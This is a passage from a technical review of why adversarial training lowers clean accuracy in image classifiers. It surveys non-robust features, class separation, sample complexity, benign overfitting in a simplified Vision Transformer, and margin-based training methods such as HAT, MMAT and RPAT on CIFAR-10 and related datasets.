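In a harder version of the experiment, every image of a given class had the same wrong class as its target. Everything a person could see in the images therefore consistently indicated a wrong class, yet the network still scored 43.7% on the original test set. On Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes, networks trained on the two versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original images. These experiments used CNNs such as ResNet-50 and predate the ViT.

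Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Training on this set without any attacks produced a network with good clean and robust accuracy. So a network seems to become vulnerable at least partly because its training images contain non-robust features, and adversarial training plausibly lowers clean accuracy by keeping the network from using them.

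But this doesn't make the loss unavoidable, because the relabelled images show only that non-robust features are enough for fair accuracy, not that high accuracy requires them. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a setting in which ordinary training picks a fragile classifier although a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. Some adversarial examples may not involve useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights, and repairing them need not reduce clean accuracy. Robust and non-robust features may also be less distinct than their definitions suggest, since *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones.

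### How far apart the classes are

If the data force a conflict in the way the stripes do, some images of different classes must lie less than $2\varepsilon$ apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in the ℓ∞ norm on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Typical budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
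|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets are separated at these budgets, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet would still be separated at the larger budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is 0.212, or 54 of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 who altered both images could bring them at most 16 steps closer.

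Yang and colleagues then prove that separated data always admit a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Suppose the classes are at least $2r$ apart, and let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all images of class $i$. Give each class a score based on the distance from the image $x$ to the nearest member of that class, and choose the class with the lowest score:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}), \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f_i(x)$$

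An unmodified image has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, and so each score by less than 1. The score for the true class stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the prediction cannot change. The argument applies to any image classifier that can represent this rule, but it gives no way to learn it, because the rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class.

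Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They object that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model overlap, because normal distributions extend over all values and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Real image classes, they argue, appear to lie far apart compared with the usual perturbation budgets.

The measured distances don't quite support that conclusion, because a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' own model would pass the same test. If we draw 50,000 examples with the 10,000 weak features described above, any two with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, nearly 20 times the $2\varepsilon$ of 0.16. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single feature, and among thousands of features at least one usually differs a lot. The sample is therefore separated, but accuracy and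 robustness still conflict, because the attacker only has to imitate the statistics of the other class, not reach a particular example of it. Yang and colleagues concede that their theorem concerns all possible images, while their measurements cover only those in the datasets.

Human vision gives a better reason to doubt an inherent conflict. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that researchers usually choose perturbation budgets so small that people can't see the change. A person who recognises the original photograph therefore recognises the attacked one too, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and noted that models outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore. Human vision thus makes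 a large unavoidable loss implausible, but it can't rule out a conflict over the last few points of accuracy, above the human level.

### The island with more room

We can modify the island example from the previous section by moving the six class-A images beside the island to −7.5 and −2.5, three to each place. Everything else stays the same, including the four class-B images at −5 and the budget of 1. The closest images of different classes are now 2.5 apart, which is more than $2\varepsilon$.

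| Island of class B | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From −5.25 to −4.75 | 100% | 96% |
| From −6.25 to −3.75 | 100% | 100% |
| None | 96% | 96% |

The edges of the wider island lie halfway between the classes, where Yang and colleagues' nearest-class rule would put them, and every image is at least 1.25 from the decision boundary. Removing the island was the best choice in the original data, but here it would lower both measures by four points. A training method that still removed it would therefore cause a loss that the data don't require.

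The wider island is harder to learn, though. The left edge can lie anywhere between −7.5 and −5 for full clean accuracy, but it must lie between −6.5 and −6 for full robust accuracy, a range one-fifth as wide. A learner therefore needs to know more precisely where the images lie. A real image has thousands of values instead of one, and the boundary must be far enough from it in every direction.

### A classifier that exists but takes more data to learn

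Yang and colleagues trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 that were close to robust on the training images but not on new ones. They used a perturbation budget of 0.031 and ten-step PGD. The column for robust accuracy on training images is calculated from the gaps they report.

| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
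| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The networks evidently had enough capacity to fit the training set robustly, and the loss of accuracy appeared on new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, raised TRADES to 84.69% clean and 52.32% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was still about nine points below that of ordinary training.

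Raghunathan and colleagues explain how correct extra training examples can make a model worse on clean data. Suppose the output equals the first input and the second input has no effect. The existing data contain no information about either input's effect, so a method that selects the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to 0. After one correct example is added in which both inputs and the output are 1, the method sets both weights to one half. This moves the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away. If the first input has a variance of 1 across the population and the second has a variance of 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Another correct example, with only the first input set to 1, would reduce the error to 0.

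Adversarial training adds examples of this kind, correctly labelled but chosen for particular directions, so it can reduce clean accuracy when data are scarce and stop doing so once there are enough. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training instead improved clean accuracy when data were very scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it as the training set grew. Both observations could be right. In concurrent theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, the gap for small perturbations first widens with more data and then closes.

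The missing data need not have labels. In robust self-training, a normally trained model labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second model trains adversarially on both the original and the newly labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's clean error is no higher than the first's, and its robust error equals its clean error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a simulated problem in which self-training removed most of the trade-off.

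On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images removed about half of the loss of clean accuracy. With these images, a CNN trained with TRADES went from 84.0% to 89.7% clean accuracy, and from 55.4% to 63.1% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Ordinary training without them reached 95.2% clean accuracy. But the extra images also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training to 96.4%, so the gap was still 6.7 points when both methods used them.

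The amount of data needed for robustness depends on how far apart the classes are. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies linear classifiers on data that some linear classifier can separate with no robust error. With $n$ training examples of $d$ values each, a standard method has a clean error of at most order $1/n$ on a certain family of such data. For every learning method, however, some distribution in that family keeps the robust error at order $d/n$ or more. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference could be large. It disappears if the gap between the classes exceeds what the budget requires by a fixed amount, called the excess margin. Robust error then also falls in proportion to $1/n$, whatever the number of values, because the learner doesn't have to place the boundary so precisely.

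Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a much worse case. For a training set of 50,000 examples, they use 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary lookup table with 4,194,304 entries determines the label from them. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

A classifier that reads the sign of the last feature is always right on clean data. But the attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier needs the lookup table. The training set contains at most 1.2% of the table, and the learner can only guess the rest, which keeps its robust accuracy below 51% on average over all possible tables. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but the number of examples needed to find it roughly doubles with every added feature. Prach and Lampert prove that exponentially many examples are enough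 whenever the inputs are bounded and a robust classifier exists. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a margin of 0.1, their formula gives 37 followed by 3,072 zeros as the number of examples, although real images are surely far easier than the worst case.

CIFAR-10 seems to share some of this structure. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the top 512 of 3,072 directions, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary CNN trained on what was left reached about 85% test accuracy. The top 16 directions hold about 72% of the variance, but a CNN trained on them alone reached only about 43%. A small perturbation can easily overwhelm directions with little variance, so a robust classifier has to rely on directions with more.

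In Prach and Lampert's experiments, doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images raised certified robust accuracy by about five points. The network's construction guarantees this accuracy against every perturbation within a budget of 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the whole change. The figures are therefore not comparable with the ℓ∞ results above. After long training, a CNN and a network without convolutions reached similar robust accuracy. That suggests that a CNN's built-in locality matters little for this kind of robustness, but the experiments did not include ViTs.

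A shortage of data explains more of these results than an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness does, since it accounts for both the large gap in accuracy between training and test images and the gains from extra data. The experiments cannot show whether enough data would eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, some loss would remain however large the training set became, and no finite dataset can test that limit.

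### Benign overfitting in a simplified Vision Transformer

Yang and colleagues' CNNs fitted their training images almost perfectly, even under attack, but did much worse on new ones. Overfitting can also be benign, meaning that a model fits noisy training data completely and still performs well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that this can happen in a simplified ViT.

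In their data, each input consists of $M$ tokens of $d$ numbers each. The first token is one of two perpendicular signal vectors, depending on the class, and both have length $\lVert\mu\rVert$. The other tokens contain only random noise, perpendicular to both signals and with standard deviation $\sigma$. The network applies self-attention once, averages the results and passes them through a fixed linear map $w_O$:

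$$f(X) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\big(x_l^\top W_Q W_K^\top X^\top\big)\, X\, W_V\, w_O$$

Training changes only the query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The formula omits the normalisation, residual connections and position embeddings of a real ViT, and it folds the MLP block into $W_V$.

The result depends on the number of training examples $N$, the signal-to-noise ratio $\mathrm{SNR} = \lVert\mu\rVert / (\sigma\sqrt{d})$, and the budget $\varepsilon$, which here limits the ℓ2 length of the change to each token. In the table, $d_h$ is the dimension of a query vector, and the thresholds leave out constant factors.

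| Budget per token | Condition on the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $\lVert\mu\rVert/\log d_h$ | $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ above a constant | Attention learns to pick out the signal |
| Larger, up to order $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ above 1 / target training loss | Attention stays uniform and the network acts as a linear model |
| $\lVert\mu\rVert$ or more | None | Every classifier has at least 25% robust error |

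In the first two cases, training drives the robust training loss down to its target, and with high probability the errors on new data satisfy

$$\text{clean error} \le e^{-C d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}, \qquad \text{robust error} \le e^{-C d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 (1-\varepsilon/\lVert\mu\rVert)^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The budget does not appear in the bound on clean error. When the signal is strong enough, both errors are close to zero, so adversarial training costs almost no clean accuracy.

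This is possible because the classes are separated by construction. The two signals are $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\mu\rVert$ apart, so a robust classifier exists for any budget below about $0.71\,\lVert\mu\rVert$. At that budget the attacker can move both signals to their midpoint, so the constant in the second case's upper limit "of order $\lVert\mu\rVert$" must be below 0.71. The theorem also shows that gradient descent can find a robust classifier, which Yang and colleagues' existence proof left open. It does not show whether photographs resemble these data.

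Even in this model, training can fail when a robust classifier exists. Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran simulations with budgets of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 times $\lVert\mu\rVert$. At 0.02 the attention settled on the signal token, and at 0.1 it stayed nearly uniform but the training loss still reached zero. At 0.5 the loss did not fall, even though a classifier that checked which signal the first token was closer to would have resisted every attack.

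The theorem's conditions are also far from real training. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the proof requires queries longer than $N^2$ and tokens longer than $N^2$ times the length of a query. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $N^2$ is 2.5 billion, while a token in ViT-B has 768 numbers. The proof also assumes that the attack finds the exact worst perturbation and that every training step uses the whole dataset. The main simulations used at most 22 training examples.

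Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested a full-size ViT-Base on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with varying amounts of added noise. Clean and robust accuracy both improved with more training images and less noise, as the theorem predicts, though most theories of learning would predict the same. The team started from a pretrained model and trained only the query, key and value matrices of its last attention layer, so the earlier layers kept the features they had learned before adversarial training began.

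## What adversarial training does to the boundary

On separated data, a boundary halfway between the classes would classify every image correctly and keep it safe from attack. Adversarially trained networks fall well short of this, so training must put their boundaries somewhere else. One explanation is that training pushes the boundary further from some images than the perturbation budget requires, which moves it past images of other classes. A second is that the network never properly learns some hard adversarial examples, and these leave it with an overcomplicated boundary. A more recent explanation is nearly the opposite, that the network learns those examples too well. All the experiments in this section used CNNs or fully connected networks, so none directly shows what happens in a ViT.

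### How to measure a margin

Nobody can calculate the exact margin of an image in a deep network in reasonable time, so researchers look for a nearby point on the other side of the boundary and measure the distance to it. Their usual tool is DeepFool, an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, explain how it works. DeepFool treats the network's outputs $g_k$ as linear around the current image $x$. If the network predicts class $c$, the ℓ2 distance from $x$ to the boundary with class $k$ is then

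$$d_k(x) = \frac{|g_c(x) - g_k(x)|}{\lVert \nabla g_c(x) - \nabla g_k(x)\rVert_2}.$$

DeepFool estimates which class boundary is closest, moves the image that distance towards it, and repeats from the new point until the prediction changes. The size of the total movement is the estimated margin. For an ℓ∞ margin, the distance at each step is the gap between the two class scores divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference. If the gap is 2 and the sum is 100, changing every pixel value by 0.02, or about 5/255, would close the gap in a linear model. In a real network, the image may still be short of the boundary after that change, which is why DeepFool may need more than one step.

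DeepFool always ends at a point that the network classifies differently, so its estimate is never smaller than the true margin. It can be larger, because the gradient may not point towards the nearest part of the boundary.

To measure the margin along one direction, a program moves the image along a straight line and uses binary search to find where the prediction changes. If the line follows an attack's perturbation, the result is the margin along an adversarial direction, which is how far the attacker would have to move the image along that line to change the prediction if the perturbation's size were not limited.

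### Margins during training

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track the average margin of 1,000 random images while CNNs and fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average margin jumped in the first epoch, then fell, quickly at first, and never returned to its peak. Training and test images had similar margins throughout.

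Under ordinary training, the boundary moves closer to the images as accuracy improves. Overfitting doesn't explain this well, because the margins were already shrinking while the test error was still falling. Adversarial training of the same architectures kept the average margin fairly high, which Mickisch and colleagues take as evidence that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the shrinking margins either. That argument is complete only if the adversarially trained networks were just as accurate. In both kinds of training, misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary kept moving towards them. These findings are correlational, because the team observed the boundary without manipulating it.

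In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervened by changing the input, without adversarial training. They spread the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image over a larger grid, filled the gaps with a constant value and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. In the main experiment, each side of the image became five times as long, so 24 of every 25 pixels were filler. The filler never varied during training, so nothing kept the loss from rising steeply when an attacker changed it. A PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0.00%, but resetting the filler pixels afterward brought it back to 88.11%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had gained accuracy by building sharp boundaries along the directions that the filler pixels added to the input space.

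The experiment shows only that an undefended CNN can have very sharp boundaries in directions that carry no information about the image. The network trained on the original images had just 0.07% robust accuracy under PGD, so it had almost no robustness to lose. The attacker also did not know about the reset. An adaptive attack would have concentrated on the original pixels and might well have succeeded, because accuracy after the reset was 0.01% when the grid was only twice as wide and high. The gain in clean accuracy may also have another cause, since the larger grid gave the network 25 times as many positions to process.

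The nearest point on the boundary gives little information about the boundary's overall shape. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found the nearest boundary point for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. They also sampled random directions in between and measured how sharply the boundary curved.

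In two ResNets, the distance to the boundary grew only slowly with each added direction, so the boundary is close to an image across a large space of directions, not just a few isolated ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it. In most cases, it also increased the number of classes just across the boundary. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did.

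Paiton and colleagues compare trained networks, so they show what accompanies adversarial training but not how the change in the boundary affects accuracy. Their results also don't cover the images that adversarial training moves to the wrong side of the boundary, because they chose only images that the networks classified correctly.

### Margin beyond what the budget requires

The separated island example shows how a boundary can move too far. Four class-B images lie at −5, between class-A images at −7.5 and −2.5, and the attacker can move any image by 1. If training removes the island of class B, the model misclassifies those four images, and its clean and robust accuracy are both 96%. An island from −6.25 to −3.75 would raise both to 100%.

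With the island in place, the images at −7.5 have a margin of 1.25, which is 0.25 more than robustness requires. After the island is deleted, their nearest boundary is at 0, so their margin is 7.5 and the excess is 6.5. These images are no safer, because the attacker could not flip them in either case.

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) compared decision boundaries in real networks and found that adversarial training similarly increased the margin along certain adversarial directions by more than robustness required. This comparison shows only that excess margin and lost accuracy occur together. To test whether one causes the other, they designed helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which is meant to limit the excess margin.

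HAT extends TRADES with a helper example for each training image. It attacks the image $x$ to find a perturbation $r$, then uses $x + 2r$ as the helper. The helper's label is the class that a normally trained network predicts for $x + r$, which is usually wrong for the original image. TRADES encourages the model to keep its prediction at $x + r$, while the helper encourages a different prediction at $x + 2r$, so together they favour a boundary between those two points.

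For a class-A image at −7.5 in the island example, the attacked image is at −6.5 and the helper is at −5.5. If the ordinary network has an island from −7 to −3, it assigns the attacked image to class B, so the helper gets the label B. The boundary should then settle between −6.5 and −5.5, which preserves the island. But if the ordinary network has only a narrow island around −5, the helper gets the label A and pushes the boundary further towards the class-B images. HAT therefore depends on where the ordinary network's boundary is.

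In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) compared HAT with other methods under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a close variant, PreActResNet-18, for SVHN. Their own method, MMAT, sets a separate budget for each image.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, clean | SVHN, AutoAttack |
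|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.50% | 47.67% | 92.47% | 50.12% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 48.33% | 91.25% | 53.44% |
| LBGAT | 85.28% | 47.29% | 92.75% | 52.02% |
| HAT | 85.95% | 47.28% | 92.88% | 51.06% |
| MMAT | 85.32% | 48.49% | 93.45% | 52.13% |

On CIFAR-10, HAT has 4.4 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and about one point less robust accuracy. The method's code release, *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022), lists 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy for the same architecture and budget, which makes HAT look somewhat better on robustness.

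In Liang and colleagues' comparison, HAT lowers natural error by 4.4 points but raises boundary error by 5.4, so total error under attack rises by 1 point. On balance, the images it recovers can still be misclassified under attack, as if the island in the earlier example had been restored but was too narrow. HAT therefore shows that some lost clean accuracy can be recovered with little loss of robustness, but not that both can improve together.

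It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the smaller margins. HAT uses an ordinarily trained network to label its helper examples, and that network could also pass on useful information about the classes. LBGAT uses no helper examples and instead guides adversarial training with the logits of a model trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is within a percentage point of HAT's, and its robust accuracy is almost the same. Guidance from an ordinarily trained network may therefore account for most of HAT's improvement.

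Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CNNs classified nearly all clean training images correctly and lost accuracy only on test images. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that this happens when a training method overestimates how much margin an image should have and pushes the boundary too far from it. The training images stay on the correct side, but unseen images of the other class may not. The four class-B images on the island would then be test images. The evidence for this explanation is also a correlation: accuracy on held-out images gradually falls as the method raises its margins.

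### A separate budget for each image

Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every image. A budget of 8/255 may be too large for an image near another class, while an image far from any boundary could tolerate more. Liang and colleagues found that raising the common budget steadily reduced clean accuracy and produced ever smaller gains in robust accuracy.

Their alternative, moderate-margin adversarial training (MMAT), first trains a network in the standard way and uses DeepFool to measure the margins of the training images. It then divides the images into groups:

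| Training images | Rule for the budget | Budget on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | No attack | 0 |
| 40% with the smallest margins | Largest margin in the group | 5/255 |
| Next 30% | Average margin in the group | 10/255 |
| 30% with the largest margins | Smallest margin in the group | 15/255 |

Because measuring every margin takes a long time, the experiments grouped the images by their largest logit, which tends to be higher for images with larger margins. The attack may still push most images in the 5/255 group across the boundary, because the budget equals the largest margin in the group. But it pushes them less far than it would with a budget of 8/255.

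In the table above, MMAT beats standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 points in clean accuracy and 0.8 points in robust accuracy. It also beats TRADES on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN TRADES's robust accuracy is 1.3 points higher. When Liang and colleagues measured the margins of 10,000 training images, MMAT's margins were in the middle of the range for the methods they compared. TRADES had the fewest images with small margins and the most with large ones.

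MMAT intervenes on the budgets, but it also adds a term to the loss that penalises a high probability for any wrong class, and it trains the network to match a less robust teacher's logits on clean images. When Liang and colleagues kept these other components and went back to a uniform budget, robustness fell, so the individual budgets do seem to contribute.

Another experiment varied the budgets and groups and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. Moving more images into the group with the smallest budget raised clean accuracy from 85.32% to 87.71% but lowered robust accuracy from 55.58% to 52.13%. Changing that group's budget from 3/255 to 7/255 raised robust accuracy by only half a point and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points, so the exact budget apparently matters little for the images nearest the boundary.

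*MMA Training* (2018) extends the idea of individual budgets by trying to maximise each image's margin directly, without a fixed budget. It reports higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training when averaged over several budgets, but the result can be much worse at a particular budget. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) collects figures for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in which MMA has 85.50% clean accuracy but only 37.20% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Standard adversarial training with weights averaged over training has 83.50% and 49.89%.

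### Hard examples and complicated boundaries

Many researchers attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the complexity of the decision boundary. The network has to bend the boundary around every training image to keep its predictions constant nearby, and the resulting boundary generalizes less well to new images. In this view, the loss comes mainly from hard adversarial examples, which the network does not learn well enough and still misclassifies after training.

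If that is right, paying more attention to hard examples should help. GAIRAT and MAIL both do this by giving more weight to training images near the boundary. In Wang and Liu's collection of results, again for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the outcome is poor:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| GAIRAT | 78.70% | 37.70% |
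| MAIL | 79.50% | 39.60% |

The comparison is not fully controlled, because the figures come from different papers and weight averaging helps the standard method. But in Wang and Liu's own run on ResNet-18, standard adversarial training without averaging still reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% robust accuracy. Giving more weight to images near the boundary seems to lower both.

Other methods do the opposite and reduce the perturbations or the weight for such images. The supplement to *Robust Alignment* places MMA and HAT in this group. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that MART, which emphasises misclassified images, also conflicts with friendly adversarial training because it concentrates on examples that friendly adversarial training avoids. Improvements have been reported for both approaches, so a method's success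 is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

The claim that networks don't learn hard examples well enough also fits poorly with their performance on training data. Yang and colleagues' CNNs resisted attack on over 90% of their training images, and *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) cites an earlier case in which the figure was close to 100%. These networks learned even hard training examples well enough to classify them correctly, perhaps by memorising them, but this did not carry over to new images.

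It is also unclear whether adversarial training makes the boundary more complex. Pictures of an adversarially trained boundary winding between the images, including those in Liang and colleagues' paper, are conceptual drawings. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature and found that the boundary became flatter near correctly classified images. The boundary could still divide the space between images into many fragments, and the greater variety of neighbouring classes they observed might be a sign of this.

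### Failed examples whose outputs change less

Wang and Liu tested the assumption about hard examples on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the mean squared difference between each test image's logits before and after a perturbation. They then averaged this difference separately for perturbed images that the model classified correctly (defended) and those it misclassified (failed).

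When a model trained on clean images was tested with random noise, the logits of failed images changed more than those of defended ones, as expected. Training on randomly perturbed images narrowed the difference. In an adversarially trained model under 20-step PGD, however, the logits of failed images changed less than those of defended ones.

Wang and Liu conclude from this that the model has learned the failed examples too well. Standard adversarial training rewards outputs that stay the same under attack. If the outputs hardly respond to a perturbation, the gradient along it provides little information for improving the boundary. The boundary then stays too close to the failed images, which makes it uneven and reduces accuracy on new images.

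The measurement is a correlation, and it has a simpler explanation. If an attack reduces one image's score gap from 6 to 2, the prediction survives a change of 4. If it reduces another image's gap from 2 to −1, the prediction fails after a change of only 3. The second gap changed less because it started closer to zero, which could have many causes, including ambiguity in the image.

Wang and Liu sort images only by whether the model classifies them correctly after the attack, so the failed group includes images that it already misclassified before the attack. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 82.92% clean accuracy and 50.61% accuracy under PGD, which suggests that about a third of the failures were already errors. A better test of over-learning would repeat the comparison using only images that the model initially classified correctly and that had similar initial score gaps.

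### Making outputs change steadily

The method that Wang and Liu built on this idea, Robust Perception adversarial training (RPAT), encourages the logits to change in proportion to the perturbation. If $x'$ is the attacked image, let $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha(x' - x)$ be a point on the way to it. With $z$ for the logits and $w$ for a weight, the loss for one image is

$$L(f(x'), y) + w \cdot \mathrm{MSE}\left(\frac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{\alpha},\ \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

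The first term is standard adversarial training. The second compares the logits' rate of change before $\tilde{x}$ with their rate after it. The experiments mostly used $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes the second term 16 times the mean squared difference between the logits at the midpoint and the average of the logits at the two ends. This term is zero when the logits change linearly from one end to the other.

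But the penalty is also zero when the logits don't change at all, so it discourages bends in the model's response without directly preventing the over-consistent outputs that Wang and Liu blame for the trade-off. If the penalty improves accuracy, that is stronger evidence that smoother outputs help than that over-consistency causes the trade-off.

Wang and Liu added the penalty to several existing methods, again with ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. They averaged the results over three runs and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

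| Dataset and method | Clean | Clean with RPAT | Robust | Robust with RPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 82.92% | 83.20% | 46.74% | 48.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.67% | 80.02% | 47.62% | 47.47% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93% | 75.44% | 46.70% | 47.03% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 56.56% | 58.22% | 25.02% | 24.88% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 55.39% | 57.50% | 24.51% | 25.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, standard | 46.32% | 47.68% | 17.07% | 17.77% |
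| Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES | 46.75% | 48.77% | 16.60% | 16.92% |

Clean accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method, robust accuracy rose in 10, and both rose in 9. The largest gain in clean accuracy was 3.2 points, on Tiny-ImageNet, for a method that also trains on pairs of differently augmented images. Robust accuracy rose by 1.2 points in the same test.

The penalty improves the trade-off fairly consistently, but most of the loss in clean accuracy remains. With the larger WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, Wang and Liu's best version without extra data augmentation reached 86.76% clean and 54.97% robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' undefended model of the same architecture had 95.29% clean accuracy, about 8.5 points more.

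### Weaker attacks on images near the boundary

*Robust Alignment*, whose authors also include Wang and Liu, tests more directly whether training on images near the boundary contributes to robustness. The experiment used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Boundary images were those that the model classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255. In separate training runs, the researchers reduced the perturbations to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for these images or for all the others.

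Reducing the perturbations for the boundary images left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Weakening them for the other images greatly reduced robustness. Because the researchers changed the attack on one group at a time, the results are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of finished models. They also agree with Liang and colleagues' finding that the perturbation budget for the images nearest the boundary hardly affected robust accuracy.

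Images with such small margins are probably a small part of the training set, so training on them differently could not have changed robust accuracy much in any case. Even so, attacking them at full strength appears to reduce clean accuracy somewhat, with little benefit. That fits the excess-margin explanation and counts against giving such images more weight.

*Robust Alignment* proposes a different explanation for the result, which is that full-strength perturbations of boundary images contain no pattern that the network can apply to new images, so they act as noise and break the boundary into fragments. It therefore reduces the perturbations for these images by a fixed ratio and adds a penalty that makes outputs vary more regularly between images. To compute the penalty, the method attacks two augmented versions of an image, such as two different crops, and blends the attacked versions.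 It then trains the network to make its prediction for the blend match a mixture of its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

*Robust Alignment* reports a better trade-off than four common baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using three ResNet-type CNNs. But the method changes both the perturbations and the loss function, so its overall results can't show whether fragmentation or excess margin caused the original drop in accuracy.

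## The decision boundary of a Vision Transformer

A search found no study that measured a ViT's margins before and after a defence, so applying the previous section's explanations to ViTs relies mainly on inference from CNNs. Researchers have studied the boundaries of undefended ViTs more directly, and some differences from CNNs make that inference less reliable.

### A curved path to the boundary

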